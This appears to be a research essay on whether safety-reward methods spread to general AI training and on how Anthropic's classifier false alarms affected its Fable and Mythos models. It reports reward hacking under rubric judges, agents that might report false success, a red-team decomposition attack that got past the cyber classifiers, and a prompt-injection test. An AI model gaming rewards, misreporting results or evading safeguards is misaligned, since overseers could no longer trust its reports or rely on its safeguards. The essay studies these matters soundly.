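The mathematics test was better at detecting damage than improvement, because the model started at 93% and had little room to rise. Each result also comes from a single training run. Latif and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so it is unknown whether giving no reward for needless refusals had the intended effect.

### Agents that use tools

Safety and ability are harder to separate in agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and file systems), because a mistake like deleting the wrong files is a failure of both.

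Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained agents with a four-part rubric that rewards choosing safe tools, giving those tools safe and correct inputs, responding safely to the user, and being helpful. Ordinary code checks nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Only the criterion about refusals needs a judge model. The table compares each model before and after training. Risk is an average over four safety tests, and lower is better. Higher is better in the other two columns.

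| Model | Risk | Using tools correctly | Avoiding false claims about tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 → 15.9 | 83.7 → 79.5 | 33.6 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 → 24.8 | 85.3 → 82.5 | 42.1 → 58.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 → 28.2 | 68.4 → 71.0 | 8.3 → 18.5 |

Both Qwen models got somewhat worse at using tools, and GLM got slightly better. The helpfulness part of the reward seems to have limited the decline. When Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without it, the tool-use score fell further, to 77.4.

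The last column looks more like a gain in ability, but the rubric may explain little of it. Loye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3Guard's verdict of safe or unsafe as the main reward. Its score for avoiding false claims about tools rose to 56.3, almost as high as with the rubric, even though that reward contained no criteria about choosing or using tools. Perhaps a model that has learned to decline is also more willing to admit that it lacks the right tool, which would be a change in willingness rather than ability, but the experiment did not test this. With the same simple reward, GLM's tool-use score dropped to zero.

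Two other studies found clearer gains. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) rewarded agents for completing tasks and penalized them for breaking the task's rules. The trained agent did more useful work than the original model and broke fewer rules. When its permissions were restricted, it completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the original and 25.0% for an agent trained on the task reward alone. Some improvement in ability is expected, since the training rewarded completed tasks. The penalty discouraged the agent from getting results by breaking rules.

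The best evidence of spillover comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trained agents to operate a computer using demonstrations instead of a reward. An agent trained on demonstrations of both ordinary tasks and handling risks scored 53.2% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, compared with 49.0% for one trained on ordinary tasks alone. Both trained for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the gain, though a greater variety of examples might. Unlike a harm classifier's score, the added demonstrations showed how to finish a harmless task by a safe route, so they taught the agent to do the work as well as to notice the danger.

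## Whether methods built for safety rewards spread to general training

Two methods built for safety rewards closely resemble methods used in general training today. They are Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, and rule-based rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024. Later papers cite both, but a citation shows only that researchers knew of the earlier work or saw a resemblance, and they may not have needed it to develop their own methods.

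### From harmlessness to general AI feedback

Constitutional AI replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. The model compared answers using broad written principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and its choices became training data for a reward model. The same procedure would work with a principle like "choose the clearer explanation". Mu and colleagues call Constitutional AI the most prominent method of training on AI feedback.

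Researchers soon used AI feedback beyond safety. Mu and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as an example. In the 2023 project UltraFeedback, a model rated answers for instruction-following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

The clearest case of borrowing is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). A large model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for every instruction. A judge model and small programs then graded pairs of answers against the checklist, and a smaller model learned to prefer the better answer. In early runs, the smaller model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist to address the request directly and in a fitting tone. They say they followed a 2023 project that had met a similar problem, as well as earlier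 work that trained with global principles, such as Constitutional AI and Sparrow, a rule-trained chatbot from 2022. An idea from safety research thus helped train a better general assistant, although it was a small part of the method and also came from another source.

The wider demand for AI feedback came from outside safety research. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the role of AI feedback in training grew in late 2024 and 2025 as the field tried to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, a program checks whether a mathematics answer or a piece of code is correct. The method worked so well that researchers wanted something similar for questions without an answer key.

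### From safety rules to rubrics

Rule-based rewards, which have a grader check an answer against many small true-or-false statements, resemble later methods even more closely. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* (Mu et al.) says they "are not limited to safety training" and suggests using them for a chatbot's personality or format. It also warns that they are tricky to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. Mu and colleagues released their code, so anyone could try using the method outside safety training.

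The best-known general version came from the company Scale AI. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) credits this paper and another from 2025 when it describes the field's adoption of rubric-based training.

*Rubrics as Rewards* cites neither Constitutional AI nor the paper by Mu and colleagues among its 40 references. Gunjal and colleagues trace their idea to evaluation rubrics, such as those of HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote grading criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Still, three of Mu's co-authors (Johannes Heidecke, Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel) also worked on HealthBench, which makes it plausible that the idea moved from safety to medicine inside OpenAI but doesn't prove it.

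Later papers give different accounts of where rubric-based rewards came from. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that the use of structured criteria as rewards has "roots in Constitutional AI". Three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the acknowledgement is notable, if late. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, place rule-based rewards and *Rubrics as Rewards* in the same family of methods. But Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe independent efforts in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety that gradually converged. They trace the rubric itself to educational testing.

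The survey's account better fits the citations in the 2025 paper. Related-work sections group methods by similarity, and two methods can be similar without one having led to the other.

Ideas have also moved from general training to safety research. Loye and colleagues, who used a rubric to train agents in safe tool use, cite a method that Gunjal and colleagues developed for medicine and science as part of the general work they were extending.

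### How a rubric becomes a reward

A verifiable reward is simple: 1 if the answer matches the known solution, and 0 if it doesn't. Good medical advice can take many forms, so there is no single text to match. Gunjal and colleagues break the judgment into 7 to 20 smaller ones that a language model can make separately. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

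r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If the only criterion is "matches the known solution", the formula gives the ordinary verifiable reward.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but a cautious doctor would start with about 150. The table shows how two invented answers score under a shortened version of the paper's rubric, using the paper's weights. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving too much, but shows no calculation.

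| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 (important) | No | No |
| Uses the patient's measurements correctly | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
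| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 (optional) | No | No |
| Avoids the error of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

Answer B correctly scores higher, but answer A still earns almost a third of the maximum score for advice that could hurt someone. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights were brittle. In their best version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

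They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 questions in each field. The best version trained with rubrics beat a model trained on scores from a judge with no rubric or reference answer by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA. These are relative gains, so a rise from 35% to about 37.5% is a 7% gain. The advantage was small over a model trained on scores from a judge that could see a reference answer.

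A further experiment, which used HealthBench questions for both training and testing, separates the effects of the rubric and the reference answer.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Its own overall impression | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
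| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

An expert reference answer and a rubric that broke the judgment into parts each added about 8 points on their own, and together they added 12.

### What carried over and what did not

A safety reward has two parts. One is the grading scheme, which covers how to split a standard into small questions, have a model answer them and combine the results. The other is the harm policy and its data. Mu and colleagues used a policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with about 6,700 conversations and 518 hand-labelled answers. The grading scheme would help grade a medical answer, such as one about acidosis, but the policy and data would not. Mu and colleagues noticed that language models judge specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Gunjal and colleagues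 found the same for medical answers, where rubrics helped small judges most.

Even the scheme needed a major addition for general training, which seems to benefit mainly from criteria written for each question. Constitutional AI used the same principles for every request, and Mu and colleagues used one set of rules for each of three kinds of response. When Gunjal and colleagues replaced question-specific criteria with a fixed list of generic ones, the model did worse because the list missed what each question required.

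Two other teams found the same pattern. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* started from a model that scored 78.1 on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. Training with UltraFeedback's four fixed qualities raised the score to 80.0, and training with a checklist for each instruction raised it to 84.1. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, trained a shopping assistant. Its helpfulness score was 55.1 with verifiable rewards alone, 58.7 with general rubrics covering qualities such as safety and formatting, and 67.6 with rubrics for each query. Adding the general rubrics to the specific ones barely changed the score (67.8) but largely stopped side effects such as duplicate recommendations.

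General grading schemes don't automatically work for safety either. On the safety section of RewardBench, the checklist method picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a leading reward model. The researchers say it is no substitute for safety training.

Research on harm is most likely to help general training when it finds a better way to make graders reliable, even if all its experiments are about harm.

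### Real gains and gamed rubrics

If safety research did speed up the development of rubric rewards, it sped up a method that improves general capabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on instruction-following, and its average score on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, though this was a single run. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) reports gains of up to 7.4 points on scientific questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to questions about images and improved a model by 4.7 points across 15 tests. Most of that improvement didn't depend on rubrics, since they beat ordinary verifiable rewards by only 0.8 to 1.7 points with the same training data.

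Some abilities also declined. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained with rubrics, did better than its starting model on several open-ended tests but worse at following precise instructions. Zhang and colleagues' model also lost 1.7 points on a test of strict formatting.

Some of the apparent gains come from reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the real task. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge newly credited the trained model with meeting. During medical training, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

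A common error was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a lenient judge might credit answer A for showing the calculation, even though it never gives the lower dose. This would raise A's reward from 0.32 to 0.45 without improving the advice.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench, so their 31% gain may be partly inflated. The 7% gain on GPQA is more trustworthy because its multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

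A better judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Frontier models given the rubric preferred the medical model trained under the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

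Harm classifiers are built to detect content that an answer should not contain. If general rubrics need better ways to penalise faults in an answer, research on harm may contribute more to general training in future than it has so far. This is speculative, because a false medical claim is harder to recognise than a forbidden topic.

### Would these methods have appeared anyway?

Rubric rewards would very probably have reached general training at about the same time without the safety work. *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* both appeared in July 2025, and two more papers on rubric rewards for general tasks followed in August. The checklist researchers believed they were the first to use checklists in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues wrote that earlier rubric work, including work on safety, had mainly graded answers or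 prepared preference data, and they presented using rubric scores directly as rewards as their own contribution. Mu and colleagues had already done this for safety in 2024. The later teams may have overlooked this or left it out, but they don't appear to have built on it.

The delay also suggests that general training needed more than the idea. OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and the method was public in 2024. Other laboratories could have adopted it then, but they seem to have become interested once verifiable rewards had succeeded in mathematics and coding and cheap models had become good enough to act as judges.

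The case is less clear for AI feedback, because the teams of 2025 all worked in a field that Constitutional AI had already influenced. Their simultaneous discoveries show that they didn't need one another, but they may still have needed the work of 2022. Another route to AI feedback was through general evaluation projects such as G-Eval and MT-Bench, which were using language models to grade answers by 2023. Chen, Han and colleagues place these projects in the same early phase as Constitutional AI. Developers already trained chatbots with reward models based on human rankings, so replacing the human rankings with a model's was a short step.

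A reasonable guess is that Constitutional AI brought general AI feedback forward by a few months to a year, and that rule-based rewards brought rubric rewards forward by a few months at most. For AI feedback, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the general method depended on the safety work, and that if it did, it would have taken nine months longer without that work. The expected speed-up is then three months. Both inputs are guesses, and the history can't narrow them much.

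Published papers may also understate the effect inside a company. OpenAI had at least a year to use its grading scheme for other purposes before outsiders could read about it. It is not publicly known whether it did.

### Giving the work to AI researchers

Much of the work on harm classifiers is a loop, and the same loop can produce a grader for almost anything.

| Step | Harm classifier | Grader for general answers |
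| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the standard | Rules on allowed and forbidden content | Criteria for a good answer |
| Generate examples | Harmful and harmless exchanges | Better and worse answers |
| Train | A classifier | A judge model |
| Attack | Jailbreaks | Answers that earn undeserved credit |
| Measure | Attacks caught and false alarms | Agreement with stronger judges |

In 2026, Yu and colleagues did most of what the right-hand column lists. They had several frontier models propose criteria, then merged the proposals. They trained a judge on the frontier models' verdicts until it reached 95% accuracy on single criteria, and then tested whether wrong answers could still earn credit. They also hid the correct value from the model that extracted answers, so that it could not copy that value.

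Other systems also automate the attack. The survey describes *EvoRubrics* (2026), in which one model writes harder criteria as another learns to meet them, and a 2025 method that trains the judge to expose weaknesses in answers. However, the models only carried out procedures that people had designed.

The experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further, because its Claude agents devised the training methods themselves. It also suggests that the work is easy to redirect, since the same approach covered ten kinds of misbehaviour. Replacing a jailbreak benchmark with one for medical advice would take little engineering. The computing would not be a serious obstacle for a large laboratory either. The checklist researchers needed about four days on eight high-end chips to grade answers to 130,000 instructions, and about three hours to train each model.

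Using the loop to improve general quality is less reliable, though, because general quality is harder to measure. A harm classifier's developers can count successful attacks and false alarms, even if some of the labels are debatable. A team of agents told to raise a rubric score could do so by producing the long, inaccurate answers that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, and might report success. Where general ability is easy to measure, as in mathematics and coding, laboratories don't need a loop from safety research, because verifiable rewards already give their agents a clear target.

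Companies are also building automated AI researchers for their own reasons. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive expects to have one by 2028. Using such agents to research harm classifiers probably teaches the companies little new about running them. It may even help safety research keep pace with capabilities. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research is hard to automate when models can hide misbehaviour, but much of the work on classifiers avoids that difficulty.

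The results of the research are more likely to spread to general training than the experience of running it. Agents searching for a better harm classifier may find a better way to train any grader, and a company could use that method in its next general model within days. The staff surveys that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking automation could also include a question about which grading methods in general training came from the safety team. Outsiders cannot learn this from citations.

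## What reducing false alarms did for deployed products

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, make it possible to measure unusually cleanly how much false alarms hurt a product's users, because the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to people and organisations it has vetted.

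Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have learned exactly the same things, so a gap between their scores on the same test reflects the safeguards or chance. Anthropic released both in June 2026, followed by version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. It updated the biology safeguards in August and the cybersecurity safeguards in September to cut false alarms.

### A deliberately cautious launch

Anthropic equipped Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. In early data, this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said that in the other sessions, Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. *Behold Mythos!* reported that even with fallbacks,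 Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on a general index of model ability.

The average was low, but most biology and chemistry requests fell back. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some harmless sessions had stopped mid-task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

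Users who see only a model's answers can't easily tell a weaker model from a stricter classifier. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension under US export controls, many people complained that it had become dumber. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing group soon found that the weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

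Nearly all the needless blocking seems to have come from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests in which the company ran harmless requests on sensitive topics without the production classifiers. Through the API, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these requests and Fable 5.1 refused none.

### Why agents run into more false alarms

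A figure like "5% of sessions" is a poor guide to long tasks, in which an agent may take hundreds of turns and a classifier checks each one. ProgramBench, for example, asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found Fable 5 fell back in 100% of these tasks. A high rate is unsurprising because the task resembles reverse engineering, which attackers also do.

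When Anthropic later ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, mainly to compare single agents with teams, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs. It completed under 1% of all turns. Both figures can be true because small risks add up. If every turn has an independent chance q of setting off a classifier, the chance of at least one fallback in n turns is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.5% and n = 250, this comes to 71%. Cutting q by 60%, to 0.2%, would lower it to 39%. So a rate that someone asking a single question would hardly notice can disrupt most of an agent's long tasks, and many can still be disrupted after a large cut in the rate. The harm from a disruption depends on whether the stronger model resumes on the next turn or the weaker one has to finish the task.

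### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. The team rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data prepared from those rules. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework should now reach Fable far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back because Anthropic considers them dual-use.

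It is hard to tell how much of the 85% figure for fallbacks came from better research. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin, blocking almost all biology queries, so part of the improvement could come simply from narrowing that margin. Anthropic also says the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would be a technical advance, but the figure combines the two effects.

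The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old one flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them truly dangerous, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests. Fallbacks have dropped by 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

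### Better judgment or looser rules?

Anthropic announced that the new cybersecurity safeguards in its September update produce 60% fewer false positives. iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, should see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the Fable 5 safeguards.

A drop in interventions is not the same as a drop in false alarms, because interventions also include correct blocks. If false alarms fell by 60% and correct blocks stayed the same, total interventions would fall by about 60% only if nearly all of them had been false alarms. That is plausible, since few people who write software are attackers. But the rules now allow some requests that were correctly blocked before, which also lowers the total.

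The main change of this kind is that Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit and defenders try to repair. Anthropic had said it wanted defenders to be able to scan their own code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches of compiled programs, because people who have only the compiled version are more often attackers. IT Brief New Zealand explained that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign), and that its safeguards respond differently to each.

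The following invented example shows how a rule change and a better classifier can combine to produce a 60% drop.

| Requests that the classifier blocks | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches of source code, which the new rules allow | 300 | 0 |
| Other harmless requests | 600 | 300 |
| Attempts to write attack software | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

Half of the reduction in this example comes from the new rule, which a company could have adopted with its old technology by deciding that helping defenders is worth the added risk. The other half comes from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes while catching the same attacks.

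Anthropic's data provides some evidence of the second kind of improvement. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as writing secure code or repairing known vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. But Anthropic partly credits its revised policy for this result, so this comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's judgment either. The cleanest test would apply both classifiers to the same requests under one fixed set of rules and report false alarms and misses for each.

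Fable 5.1's classifiers also remain more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking. A more capable model can therefore have more false alarms even as classifiers improve, because a harmful request that the classifiers miss could do more damage.

### Did the classifiers miss more attacks?

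Anthropic published evidence on missed attacks along with the lower false-alarm rates for cybersecurity, which it had not done for the August biology update. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's collection of harmful examples. This rules out a large drop in their ability to catch ordinary attacks, but they could have become slightly worse and still got the maximum score.

In a harder test, the attacker was a language model without safeguards. It could send 400 requests and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Its tasks included encrypting a victim's files and stealing data. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, so loosening the rules and reducing false alarms did not obviously make the system easier to break, at least on tasks that remained forbidden.

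Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, probed the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests for about 74 hours. It sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. The rules allowed many of the individual requests, such as requests to explain a class of vulnerability, so catching them would have required a stricter policy or a classifier that could connect separate conversations.

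False alarms can also make a system less safe when they send work to a weaker model. paddo points to an Anthropic test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The test used a strong automated attacker, and fallback models answered 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was against a fallback model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifiers may have sent the most dangerous requests to the fallback models. But Anthropic also found in a broader audit that fallbacks made the system's behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Some of the benefit from fewer false alarms should therefore count as safety.

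### What a fallback costs

The loss in a guarded system's score depends on how often the safeguards intervene and how much worse the fallback model does. If f is the share of tasks intercepted, m the full model's average score on those tasks, and b the average score when the fallback model takes over, then

loss = f × (m − b).

If the safeguards stop the task altogether, b is zero. A company can reduce the loss by intervening less often, which lowers f, or by providing a better fallback model, which raises b.

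Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, shows why m and b should come from the intercepted tasks. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards switched Fable to Opus partway through 20.9% of its attempts, as Digital Applied (2026) reported from Anthropic's June documentation. Using the overall averages, the formula predicts a loss of

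0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) = 1.1 points.

The actual gap between Mythos and Fable was 3.7 points. If safeguards caused all of it, each interception lowered the score on that task by an average of about 18 points (3.7/0.209), over three times the average difference between Mythos and Opus. Perhaps the classifiers tended to interrupt the tasks on which Mythos had its biggest advantage. Opus also had to continue another model's half-finished work, which may be harder than starting afresh. Some of the gap could be due to chance.

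Fallbacks probably lowered Fable 5.1's score very little on Toolathlon, a test of office work and other tasks that use many software tools. Fable scored 77.8% with its safeguards on, while Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% by itself. Of Fable's 324 attempts, 11 involved a fallback and the classifiers ended another four. Even if all 15 failed and would have succeeded without the safeguards, the score would have dropped by only 4.6 points. The true drop is likely smaller, since the fallback model is about as good as Fable at this test.

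The choice of fallback model can matter as much as the number of false alarms. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology requests. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, and it scored lower than Mythos 5 at finding errors in laboratory procedures (61.1% against 66.6%). But it scored higher than Mythos 5 on the hardest problems in BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis (51.8% against 44.7%). On problems like these, a fallback might not give the user a worse answer, if Opus 5's own safeguards allow it to respond.

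### The most that fewer false alarms can recover

At best, better classifiers can restore Fable's score to that of Mythos. The table shows published percentage scores for tests run on both versions.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
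| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (a newer version) | 5 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work) | 5.2 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 0.7 |

The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks emphasize fields such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. paddo concludes that none of the tasks involves cybersecurity, so the classifiers were interrupting work there was no reason to block. Given the emphasis on other fields, this is likely true of most of the tasks, but a few could still be security-related.

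According to a note on Anthropic's launch page, which paddo quotes, the gap reflects tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Fable 5.1's 55.8% therefore doesn't show the benefit of the newest safeguards, and the product customers received may have scored higher. Each score also has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the data are consistent with a true gap from about zero to ten points.

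If the safeguards caused the full 5.1-point difference, they must have intercepted at least 5.1% of the attempts, because an interception can't lose more than the whole task. If they intercepted 20.9%, as they had with Fable 5 on the earlier version of the test, each interception lowered the score on that attempt by about 24 points on average. Perfect classifiers would have raised Fable's score from 55.8% to 60.9%. The new model brought a much larger gain, with Mythos rising from 45% to 60.9% between versions 5 and 5.1 without any help from fewer false alarms.

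Fable rose by about 14 points over the same period. Fewer interventions don't seem to have contributed, since the gap to Mythos grew from 3 points to 5. That growth could be chance, but the gap could also have grown even as the classifiers improved, because each interruption lowers the score more when the full model gets better and the fallback stays the same. Suppose Opus 4.8, the fallback, would score 30% on the intercepted tasks and the full model's score on them matches its average. Intercepting 20% of version 5's tasks would lower its score by 0.20 × (45 − 30) = 3 points. Intercepting only 16% of version 5.1's tasks would lower its score by 0.16 × (60.9 − 30), or about 5 points.

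On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, changes in the safeguards may explain more of the improvement. Fable's score rose from 17.05% to 31.4% between versions 5 and 5.1. Fable 5 got zero for any task on which its safeguards intervened, whereas a fallback model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that interventions probably lowered the scores. If they had affected 20% of Fable 5's tasks, and those tasks were of average difficulty, its score without them would have been about 21%. Roughly four of the 14 points gained would then have come from the change in how interventions were handled, and the rest from a better model.

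Scores should recover most in fields where the original classifiers blocked almost everything. LLM Stats lists 66.0% for Mythos 5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical questions, and assumes that Fable 5 would in practice perform about as well as Opus 4.8, at 56.9%. On that assumption, the launch safeguards lowered the score by 9.1 points. If the August update had cut interceptions on this test by 85%, with the same fallback model, the loss would have fallen to 0.15 × 9.1 = 1.4 points. Fable 5 would have gained almost eight points with no new medical knowledge.

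Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science with safeguards on, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero, given standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points when Anthropic ran the test in September. Comparing it with the earlier 5.1-point gap wouldn't show whether the classifiers had improved since version 5.1, because that gap came from a different test. Fable's score had been 52.6% in September. Most of the 22-point rise probably came from the new model, though fewer classifier interventions may have contributed.

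Further work on false alarms could add very little on such a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that larger differences remain in cybersecurity and biology, where the two versions still have different safeguards. Anthropic's benchmark table gives scores in those fields for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. Much of the blocking in these fields is intentional, so Fable would remain below Mythos even if its classifier followed Anthropic's rules perfectly. Users with legitimate work in these areas can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for looser safeguards.

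## Whether better classifiers bring stronger models to market sooner

Getting access to a model matters more to the public than regaining a few benchmark points. If a company holds back its strongest model until its classifiers are good enough, progress on classifiers can bring the release forward. Anthropic's 2026 releases are a good test of this because the company repeatedly explained what it was waiting for.

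### From restricted preview to public launch

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in the system card that it would not make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, roughly 50 partners got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Before a wider release, Anthropic had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky Opus model, according to a company statement quoted by the software blogger Simon Willison.

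On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards yet. The difficulty was making them both strong and precise. A week later, the company released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from that position to a general release.

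The classifiers had improved in the meantime. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them for rewards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. But Anthropic had also accepted lower precision. According to the Fable 5 system card, it put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". The launch therefore depended mainly on catching attacks, and most of the work on reducing false alarms came later. Earlier progress on precision still helped, because a less precise classifier would have had to block even more harmless requests to be equally robust.

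In the month before launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company didn't name those teams. If the staff came from model training, the push for better classifiers slowed capability research slightly while speeding up the release. If they came from other safety teams, it slowed those teams' research instead.

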